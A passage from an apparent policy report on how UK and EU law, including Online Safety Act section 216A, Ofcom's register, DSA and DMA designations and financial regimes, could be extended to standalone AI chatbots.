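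By then MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill, and the Lords were most of the way through theirs. The Lords accepted the amendment on 18 March by 83 votes to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Commons first considered it on 14 April, as one of 532 Lords amendments (House of Commons Library, 2026). The bill became law on 29 April (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026), and the new power took effect the same day.

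That was less than five months after Narayan's request, which is fast for legislation. But Parliament had only given a minister the power to act, so Royal Assent itself placed no new duties on the makers of standalone chatbots.

### What section 216A allows

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. Section 216A lets the secretary of state amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, except section 234, which defines harm. A power to amend an Act of Parliament by regulations is known as a Henry VIII power.

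The power applies to "AI services", meaning internet services that can generate AI content, or have a part that can, regardless of how much of their content is AI-generated. The definition does not mention conversation, web search or a second user, so it covers a standalone chatbot, an image generator, an online word processor with a button that drafts emails, and an airline's help bot if a language model writes its replies. Australia's residual category is similarly broad, and it also left the sorting of services for later.

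The minister may use this broad power only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK, either from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or help with priority offences. The second purpose does not depend on whether anything the software writes is illegal. Regulations made for that purpose could settle the doubt about whether section 10 of the Act makes the company responsible for a fraudster who drafts scam messages in a private chat.

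The regulations can give AI companies most of the duties that social networks and search engines already have concerning crime. These include:

- assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content, handling complaints and keeping records;
- tackling fraudulent advertisements, whether or not AI made them;
- reporting material that shows child sexual exploitation or abuse;
- paying fees to Ofcom.

Regulations can give Ofcom matching powers to demand information, impose fines, write codes of practice and issue notices about terrorism and child abuse material. Some of the Act's existing duties concern only "priority" illegal content, but regulations may impose similar duties on AI services for illegal content of every kind. That could matter for intimate images, because creating one without consent was not a priority offence when Ofcom opened its case against X.

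A minister can exempt some kinds of service, set thresholds, or write different rules for different tools within one service. In effect, the minister can choose whether to classify whole services or individual tools. Regulations could cover an assistant's image generator but not its translation feature, or cover whole services above a certain size. If they cover companies based abroad, they must include tests for a link with the UK that are equivalent to the tests for other services.

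Bringing a reply within the duties does not make it illegal. This is the main difficulty for request (a), where probably nobody had the intention that the offence of encouraging serious self-harm requires. If regulations only extended the present duties, the company would have to assess the risk that its assistant produces illegal content, but the encouraging reply might not count as illegal content. Ministers could address this under section 216A, which expressly lets them amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including the provision on whose intention counts for a bot's output.

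If ministers used the power in that way, the same passage about self-harm could be lawful on a website, where a person wrote it without meaning harm, but illegal content when a model wrote it. A cautious company might then block discussions of self-harm that help people. Ministers would also have to replace intention with another test, such as whether a reasonable person would expect the words to encourage someone in the user's position to self-harm, and the section does not specify one.

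Both Houses must approve regulations in draft. The section sets no deadline for making them, since it provides only that the minister "may" do so. Section 249 instead requires a progress report to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless the government lays draft regulations first.

### The case for delegation and the case against it

The UK government explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) that it did not yet have the evidence to say which duties would work for chatbots, which differ from search engines and social networks. Gathering that evidence first might mean waiting for another suitable bill. The government considered the power "appropriately constrained and predictable", because the two purposes limit it and the new duties would resemble existing ones. It chose the procedure that requires both Houses to approve a draft partly because of the "Henry VIII nature of the power".

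Peers from several parties were unconvinced. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026) and warned that a future government could use it to remove all regulation of AI. The enacted text makes that hard. A minister may exclude AI services from the Act's definitions, and "amend" includes repeal, but the power may be used only for, or in connection with, reducing the risks from illegal content and crime. A court could strike down regulations that plainly served the opposite purpose, but it would be much harder to challenge a minister who weakened the rules and argued that lighter duties would be easier to enforce.

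Lord Russell of Liverpool, who sits with no party, had served on the committee that examines such regulations. He called the quality of much of this legislation "lamentable" and said that ministers very often sent it without a useful explanation or any assessment of its effects. He was also unimpressed by several of the previous year's regulations under the Online Safety Act. He added that the Conservatives had taken many Henry VIII powers in government. The Hansard Society's *Who Controls UK Immigration Law?*, a podcast from a research charity that studies Parliament, cited the bill's AI amendments as an example of the problems of rushed law-making and executive overreach.

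Lord Hanson, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that Parliament could reject the regulations. It can, but it cannot amend them and very rarely votes them down. A peer who wants chatbots in the Act but objects to one exemption must accept the exemption or lose the regulations altogether. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked for the equivalent of the "super-affirmative" procedure, under which ministers publish a proposal, take account of Parliament's response and only then lay the final version. He also wanted a commitment that the regulations would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. The enacted section permits that change but does not require it, and it provides for the ordinary form of approval.

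The most persistent critic was Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online. Her objections, in Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, were less constitutional. She thought the amendment "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". Officials had told her they planned to narrow the definition later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. The power dealt only with illegal content, so it would not cover a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager without breaking the criminal law. It would not help parents with a child in crisis either, because Ofcom does not have to handle individual complaints.

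Kidron's worry about narrow scope looks weaker since the government proposed in December to consider a wide range of AI services. But the restriction to illegal content is in the section itself, so no consultation can remove it. On redress, regulations could make companies run their own complaints procedures, but a user whose complaint failed would still have no right to a decision from Ofcom. Australia's new law, by contrast, lets users sue. Kidron also doubted whether more duties would achieve much under a system with weak enforcement, and the unpaid fines Ofcom has imposed give her some support.

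Parliament could have stated in the bill that standalone chatbots are within the Act, and left only the details and exemptions to regulations. Under the version it passed, a minister can decide not to cover them at all. The government's best argument is that nobody in March 2026 could have written good detailed duties for chatbots in the few weeks left, but that doesn't explain why Parliament also had to leave coverage open.

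### The Lords' criminal offence

One of Kidron's amendments would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. It would also have criminalised supplying a chatbot without assessing those risks, or releasing one without acting on a risk the assessment had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. According to Clement-Jones's later summary in Parallel Parliament's record, other amendments in the package would have banned coercive design and made senior executives personally liable.

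This plan had an advantage over the government's. Its test was what the company had supplied, so prosecutors would not have needed to find a human intention behind each reply. It would have applied without regulations from a minister or a code from Ofcom, and it would have covered some content that is not illegal in itself.

But the terrorism clause did not require intent and gave no defence to a company that had taken reasonable care. Read literally, it could have made a supplier a criminal for one answer among millions, even if a novelist had asked for a violent character's speech. Davies asked whether the engineer, the employee who pressed "publish", the chief executive or the investors would go to prison, and whether Apple would be liable for listing the app. The definition of a chatbot, a system designed to mimic a human or human conversation, might not have covered a plain image generator,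 which takes a description and returns a picture.

On 18 March the Lords accepted both Kidron's amendments and the government's, although Kidron had told them the choice between the two was "a binary". The bill therefore went back to the Commons with both the ministerial power and the offences. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, by Figueiredo (2026), nonetheless describes the vote as support for the campaigners' proposals over the government's approach.

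*UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that MPs rejected the offences on 14 April. The government offered the progress report instead. Two days later, according to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and called the offer "process not action". Hanson answered that the two sides shared an aim but disagreed about "the most effective and enforceable way" to achieve it.

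Law firms have since given clients different accounts of the result. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act creates an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate prohibited content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* still treated the offence as a proposal in June 2026. The evidence is strongly against Clyde & Co's account. Section 249 of the Act provides for the progress report that ministers offered in place of the offences, and Parliament would have had no reason to enact it if the offences had survived.

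The confusion may come from the Act's offences about tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* also lists. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the child abuse offence includes AI models "optimised" to create such material. A general-purpose assistant is not optimised for that, even if a determined user can get it to produce such an image.

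Parliament did accept personal liability for executives in one narrower case. According to Osborne Clarke, a manager can commit an offence if the company fails to comply with an Ofcom decision about intimate images. Ofcom has to issue the decision first, so the manager has had a warning, whereas Kidron's main offence would have applied to the first bad answer.

### The December 2026 consultation

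The government opened its consultation on 8 December 2026, more than seven months after it obtained the power. It asked how, not whether, to close the gap, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The reason it gave was inconsistency. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), two chatbots that pose a similar risk "can have different protections in place" because only one of them searches the internet or lets users share its answers.

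The consultation asks which services the Act should cover and what it should require of them. It considers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, as well as chatbots. The harms that concern ministers include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content, or face the same maximum fines as other regulated companies.

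Tools that act for the user may be the hardest of these to fit into the Act. If an agent opens 50 bank accounts for a fraudster, the harm comes from its actions, and the text it generates along the way may be ordinary. Duties about illegal content would not cover this, but the second purpose in section 216A would, because opening the accounts could help somebody commit fraud, which is a priority offence. The company would still need a way to tell the fraudster's agent from one working for an accountant with 50 clients.

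Reuters reports that ministers propose to create a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom. This is cleaner than classifying chatbots as a kind of social network, because duties could be designed for chatbots without also having to suit forums. It would also avoid the question of who counts as the "other user" of a chatbot.

A new category would also overlap with the existing search category. An assistant that searches the web is already a search service, with duties to protect children from harmful content as well as duties about crime. The power in section 216A covers only crime. If the regulations moved such an assistant from the search category to the new one, it could lose the duties that protect children, unless the regulations preserved them. If it belonged to both, its maker would have to separate answers that used a search from answers that did not, which is the distinction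 the government wants to stop relying on. The simplest solution would be to leave existing duties as they are and apply the new ones to every answer.

Whichever services it covers, the new category would change the results for only some of the imaginary assistant's five requests:

| Request | Likely effect of regulations under section 216A |
|---|---|
| (a) Encouragement to self-harm | The reply comes within the duties, but counts as illegal only if the regulations deal with intention |
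| (b) Wrong answer to a health question | Little change, because a mistake is seldom a crime |
| (c) Generated image | The assistant's maker has duties even before the user posts it, if the image is illegal |
| (d) Naming a fund to buy | No direct change, because financial law decides who may give advice |
| (e) Opinion on a mole | Little change, for the same reason as (b) |

The clearest gain is in (c), where Ofcom could act against xAI for failing to reduce the risk of illegal images in the standalone version of Grok, even if users never shared those images.

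The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Section 249 required the government to report on its progress by the end of 2026 because it did not plan to lay a draft before then.

### Children's access to chatbots

Parliament passed a second power on the same day. The part of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 headed *Online safety etc* adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act. That section lets the secretary of state require companies to prevent or restrict access to particular internet services or features for children below a chosen age. The regulations could, for example, set a daily time limit or close a feature at night.

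Section 214A is wider than section 216A because it covers any risk of harm to children, including harm from lawful content. It could therefore answer part of Kidron's complaint, since a minister could keep under-16s away from chatbots that play romantic partners without showing that anything the chatbots write is illegal. But its main tool is control over access, which makes it narrower in another respect. A minister could use it to keep a 15-year-old off a manipulative chatbot or limit their time on it, but it would be a poor basis for general rules on how that chatbot talks to adults.

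The two sections also differ in how much freedom they leave the minister. Section 216A never obliges the minister to make regulations. Under section 214A, the minister "must" make whatever provision they consider appropriate after a consultation on children's lives online, which opened in March 2026, and must have regard to the responses. The minister still has wide discretion, since they could consider very little appropriate. Regulations under section 214A can amend other Acts too, but only where the new restrictions make a change necessary.

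Neither power covers an adult who has become dependent on a chatbot that breaks no law.

### How long the Treasury takes to move the financial perimeter

British financial law has had a power of this kind for a quarter of a century. The Treasury can extend the regulatory perimeter by amending the Regulated Activities Order, and both Houses must approve any extension. Unlike section 216A, this power has an urgent procedure, which lets the Treasury act first and obtain approval within 28 days.

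Buy-now-pay-later credit is a good test of whether having such a power helps a government act quickly, because almost everyone agreed that the gap existed. Lenders such as Klarna did not need authorisation to let shoppers split a purchase into a few interest-free payments, because the order exempted interest-free credit repaid within a year in no more than 12 instalments. The exemption also covered arrangements that few people wanted to regulate, such as a dentist letting a patient pay a bill in instalments.

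In February 2021 Christopher Woolard, the FCA's former interim chief executive, called for urgent regulation in a review for its board. The government agreed the same day. It published draft legislation two years later but had not finished it by the 2024 general election. The next government consulted again that October, and the Treasury made the order in July 2025. The order ended the exemption for outside lenders but kept it for sellers who give credit to their own customers. The new regime was set to start on 15 July 2026, to give the FCA time to write its rules and firms time to prepare.

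Bringing cryptoassets under financial regulation took longer. In October 2018 a taskforce of the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England reported that tokens such as bitcoin were largely outside the regulatory perimeter, and the government promised to consult on whether to extend it. Cryptoasset firms had to register under money-laundering rules from January 2020, and restrictions on advertising followed in October 2023. The Treasury did not lay the main regulations before Parliament until December 2025, and the full regime starts in October 2027.

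| | Gap identified | Legislation | Rules apply | Time from gap to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-now-pay-later | February 2021 | Order made July 2025 | July 2026 | 5 years 5 months |
| Cryptoassets | October 2018 | Regulations laid December 2025 | October 2027 | 9 years |
| Standalone chatbots | December 2025 | Regulations planned for 2027 | No date | Over a year at least |

The starting dates involve some judgement. Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 already implied that the Online Safety Act did not cover a chatbot without search or sharing, and counting from that letter would add a year to the last row. The crypto gap could equally start with the first bitcoin exchanges.

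The Treasury wasn't waiting for Parliament to give it a power to regulate new activities in either the credit case or the crypto case. Credit regulation was delayed largely by deciding what to leave out and by a change of government. Crypto was also difficult because the products kept changing and ministers were unsure for years how much of the market they wanted to regulate. Section 216A lets the government act without waiting for a suitable bill, but the government must still decide whether to exempt the airline's help bot or the word processor. Its argument that delegation would let it "move quickly" is therefore weaker than it seems.

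Regulating chatbots may take less time than regulating buy-now-pay-later credit did, because public pressure is stronger. The government has also already decided to act on chatbots and has a regime to extend, with a regulator, codes and penalties in place. However, buy-now-pay-later lenders also had an existing consumer credit regime to join, and the government had decided to act on the first day.

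Ofcom's work could also take time. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the illegal content duties did not apply until March 2025, because Ofcom first had to assess the risks and write codes of practice. If Ofcom took as long after regulations made in mid-2027, the duties on standalone chatbots would begin in late 2028. It should need less time, though, because it can adapt its existing codes. The regulations could also apply some duties, such as the duty to assess risks, before the codes are ready.

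The Treasury could use its own power to act on request (d). It could amend the order to specify whether a general-purpose assistant that recommends a named fund to a particular user is giving regulated advice, a question the FCA's guidance cannot settle. So far it has agreed only to study AI's effect on the perimeter with the FCA.

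## Designation powers

A designation is a formal decision that a named service, firm or product belongs to a regulated class. It can single out one company without changing the wording that applies to everyone else, which makes it attractive for dealing with a product such as ChatGPT. But governments use the word for decisions with very different effects. Some designations move a service that the law already covers into a stricter tier, and others settle whether a disputed product meets the existing definition. A designation extends the law's coverage only when it applies to something that the ordinary definition leaves out.

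### Very large services in the EU

Article 33 of the Digital Services Act bases the designation of very large platforms and search engines on their number of monthly users, regardless of how dangerous they are. The threshold is 45 million, about 10% of the EU's population. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the European Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5%.

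Companies must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission can rely on those numbers, ask for more information or use other evidence, but if it uses anything beyond the published number, it must give the company 10 working days to respond. A company that has declared itself above the threshold has no such right under Article 33. The Commission can also designate a service whose company refuses to publish a number. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the designation ends if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

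Officially, the Commission's designation in August 2026 only moved ChatGPT to a higher tier, because both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as a search engine since 2024. In practice, the designation also turned a contested reading of the Act into a formal decision, which a company can challenge in court.

The procedure depends heavily on companies' own user counts. PPC Land (2026) notes that one pornography site appears on the Commission's list with exactly 45 million users, which looks more like an estimate than a count. Companies also have some choice about whom to include. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and only the other sellers' goods make it a platform. It argued that the Commission should not have counted all of its 83 million users. *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Commission, 2025) records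 that the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025. Because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' information, the court let the Commission count everyone.

That ruling gives AI companies a good reason to record which users trigger a web search. With those records, a company can report only those users, as OpenAI does. Otherwise, it may have to count all its users.

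Article 33 sets no deadline for a designation. The Commission designated the online shop Shein two months after Shein reported 108 million users. It designated ChatGPT about ten months after OpenAI published its user count in October 2025. OpenAI then has four months to comply, so ChatGPT's stricter duties begin more than a year after that count. The delay probably reflects how hard ChatGPT was to classify, but a chatbot can gain tens of millions of users in that time. Penalties take even longer. In May 2026, two years after designating the marketplace Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

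In its 2025 report, the European Commission concluded that the Act's definitions could cover new technologies as they emerge. It added that generative AI might lead it to revisit that conclusion in its evaluation of the whole Act, due by November 2027.

### Ofcom's register of large services

Section 95 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to keep a register of services that meet thresholds set by ministers. These services have duties beyond those that apply to every regulated service. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, which first appeared on 10 July 2026, has 39 entries in three categories. Category 1 mainly contains the big social networks, Category 2A contains search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users, and Category 2B contains services that offer direct messages and have more than 3 million monthly UK users.

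The two AI services on the register are ChatGPT Search and Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook. Both are in Category 2A. *Uber Eats, Airbnb face UK online safety duties, Wikipedia avoids top tier* (Figueiredo, 2026) lists ChatGPT Search among the less expected names.

Ofcom attached a footnote to each of these entries. OpenAI's additional duties apply to the search engine and the search content it presents, and Ofcom has not found that they apply to everything ChatGPT writes. The European Commission left the equivalent question open. In Britain, these duties therefore do not cover the self-harm conversation in request (a), however many people use the assistant.

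The entry is also relevant to assistants that search through another company's index. OpenAI relies partly on other companies' search engines, yet Ofcom decided that ChatGPT includes a search engine. Ofcom published the register without its individual decisions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI raised this reliance with Ofcom.

Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and the standalone version of Grok are not on the register. This may be because too few people in the UK use their search features, or because Ofcom was still completing some assessments in July. Ofcom can demand information and compare it with other research, so it does not have to rely on a company's own user figures.

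Registration has had little practical effect so far. According to Slaughter and May, some duties applied immediately, but many of the most significant ones depend on codes that Ofcom has promised by mid-2027. One of these codes, on fraudulent advertising, will apply to ChatGPT Search, and its draft contains 40 measures.

Small services stay off the register even if they are dangerous. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot add a service with too few UK users, though it can still enforce the duties that apply to services of every size. Joi.com, a companion site that Ofcom is investigating, had at most 300,000 UK users in late 2025, a tenth of the lowest threshold. Parliament changed the bill in 2023 so that ministers could base Category 1 on a service's functions alone, but the regulations ministers made in 2025 require a large audience in every category. If ministers set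 thresholds for AI services under section 216A, they will again have to decide whether to require a large audience.

### The Wikimedia case

Tests based on size and function can also catch services that nobody had in mind. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) quotes a member of the public who had read a High Court judgment on the thresholds. According to that person, a minister called a meeting in July 2024 because she was worried that "outliers" such as Google Maps and eBay might fall into Category 1. eBay ended up in Category 2B, and Google Maps is not on the register.

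The judgment came from a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Category 1 services must offer adults a way to verify their identity and tools to filter out unverified users. Those duties may suit a social network better than Wikipedia, which depends on volunteers who edit each other's work, often under pseudonyms. The foundation argued that the thresholds were too broad. It lost in August 2025, though the judge warned that his ruling did not give Ofcom and the minister permission to impose a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

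The foundation nonetheless got much of what it wanted. The case delayed the register by about a year, and Ofcom left Wikipedia out of Category 1. Ofcom instead listed it as an "emerging" service, which means it comes close to the thresholds but has no additional duties. Without Ofcom's full reasoning, it is hard to know whether Wikipedia had too few users or lacked the kind of recommender system that Category 1 requires.

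Litigation could delay the duties again. A company has a month to appeal to the Upper Tribunal against an entry on the register, and Ofcom confirms that an appeal suspends the additional duties until the tribunal decides. A challenge to an EU designation does not automatically suspend the resulting duties. The British rule protects a company from spending heavily on duties that may not apply to it, but it also gives companies a reason to bring weak appeals.

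### Rulings on disputed medical products

Under Article 4 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the European Commission can decide whether a product or group of products meets the definition of a medical device. It must do so if a member state makes a properly reasoned request, and it can also do so on its own initiative. In either case, it must first consult the Medical Device Coordination Group. Its decision applies throughout the EU, so a product's status is the same in every member state.

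In 2017, the Commission used an earlier version of this power to rule that cranberry products for preventing or treating cystitis, a bladder infection, were not medical devices. Some makers had sold them as devices, arguing that compounds in cranberries physically stop bacteria from sticking to the bladder wall. But a product that works mainly the way a drug does is not a device, and the European Medicines Agency had advised that a mechanical effect was highly unlikely.

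A government worried about health chatbots could ask for a ruling on them in the same way. That would probably be quicker than waiting for a suitable case to reach the Court of Justice, and it would suit products on which national regulators disagree, such as a chatbot whose maker promises to interpret blood tests but disclaims diagnosis. However, the Commission would have to apply the existing definition, which relies on the maker's stated purpose, so it could not use Article 4 to classify the imaginary assistant as a medical device merely because people send it photographs of moles.

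### Products with no medical purpose

Annex XVI of the same Regulation extends the device rules to six groups of products whose makers claim no medical purpose. These include coloured contact lenses, wrinkle fillers, and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. A badly made coloured lens can damage the eye just as a corrective one can.

The Commission can add groups of products without a medical purpose to Annex XVI if they resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks, and if the addition would protect people's health. A disclaimer that a chatbot has no medical purpose would therefore help bring it under the regulation rather than keep it out. The Commission could argue that a chatbot's opinion on a mole carries much the same risk as that of an approved skin cancer app.

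The group would be difficult to describe. "Software that gives opinions on users' symptoms" would include nearly every general-purpose assistant, and their makers would have to follow rules designed for products with a defined use. Most existing entries are physical products that do one thing to the body, so it is much easier to write safety specifications for them. The Commission does not appear to have proposed adding chatbots.

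### Critical suppliers to banks

The UK's regime for critical third parties extends supervision to companies that do not provide financial services. Banks and insurers run much of their business on a few cloud providers' computers, and those providers do not need the FCA's authorisation to serve them. In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the usual procedure, which includes three months for the company to make its case.

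The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They covered the British or European cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, as the government announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reported that the EU had already designated 19 technology firms under a similar law in November 2025, including the same Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

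None of the nine companies on the British list mainly builds AI models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon develop AI, but the Treasury chose them as cloud providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had wanted the government to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). This reply did not commit it to designating an AI developer.

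The Bank of England's deputy governor gave a likely reason for not designating AI developers. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, accepted that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would endanger financial stability, but the evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system. She expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. The case for designating a developer would be much stronger if most large banks relied on its model to approve payments and could not easily switch to another.

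A designated company must manage the risks to its critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers, especially during a major incident. The regulators can demand information, make rules and enforce them. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight is limited to the resilience of services supplied to UK financial firms. The regulators could act if a cloud provider's failure shut down several banks' apps, but they could not use this regime if a model running on that cloud recommended an unsuitable fund, because the service would have been working normally. Designating the maker of the imaginary assistant would therefore not help the user in request (d).

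Part 5A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the Treasury a more promising power for that request. The Treasury can designate financial activities, and the FCA can then make rules for anyone who carries them on, without requiring them to hold a licence. The Treasury has used this power for short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The Act gives other examples but does not limit the Treasury to them.

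In principle, the Treasury could designate the activity of recommending named investments through an automated tool. The FCA could then require an assistant to ask about debts and savings before it recommends a fund, without requiring the assistant's maker to become an authorised adviser. This would avoid some of the cost of full authorisation, although a cautious company might still train its assistant to refuse to recommend investments. The Treasury does not appear to have proposed such a designation.

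### ChatGPT as a possible gatekeeper

OpenAI could also be designated a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on fair competition that imposes special duties on the largest digital companies. PPC Land notes that the Act covered none of the three companies whose services the Commission designated in August 2026. ChatGPT could make OpenAI a gatekeeper only if it belonged to one of the ten types of service listed in the Act.

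ChatGPT could fit two of the Act's categories, online search engines and virtual assistants. The Act defines an online search engine in nearly the same words as the Digital Services Act, but calls it a "digital service" instead of an "intermediary service". OpenAI therefore could not avoid this definition by arguing that a service which writes its own answers is not an intermediary. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An assistant that books a restaurant through another company's app fits that description well.

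The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes a test of financial size and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI is easily large enough, but it only launched ChatGPT's search function at the end of October 2024. If 2025 was its first year above the user thresholds, the presumption cannot apply to ChatGPT as a search engine before 2028. ChatGPT might meet the three-year requirement sooner if everyone who uses it as an assistant were counted, but OpenAI's published EU figures cover only search.

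After a market investigation, the Commission can designate a company that falls short of the presumption's thresholds, or impose some of the duties on one that is likely to have an entrenched position soon. It can also decline to designate a company that meets the thresholds. In February 2024 it decided not to designate Microsoft for Bing, although Bing met the thresholds, because it did not consider Bing an important gateway between businesses and their customers. OpenAI could point out that Google Search still has about twice as many EU users as ChatGPT's search function, but that argument may not work for long if ChatGPT keeps growing quickly.

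A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals', and needs users' consent to combine their personal data across its services. If it runs a search engine, it must also share some search data with competitors. These duties could help the user in request (d) if the company behind the assistant sold its own funds and tended to recommend them first. They would not require the company to do anything about request (a).
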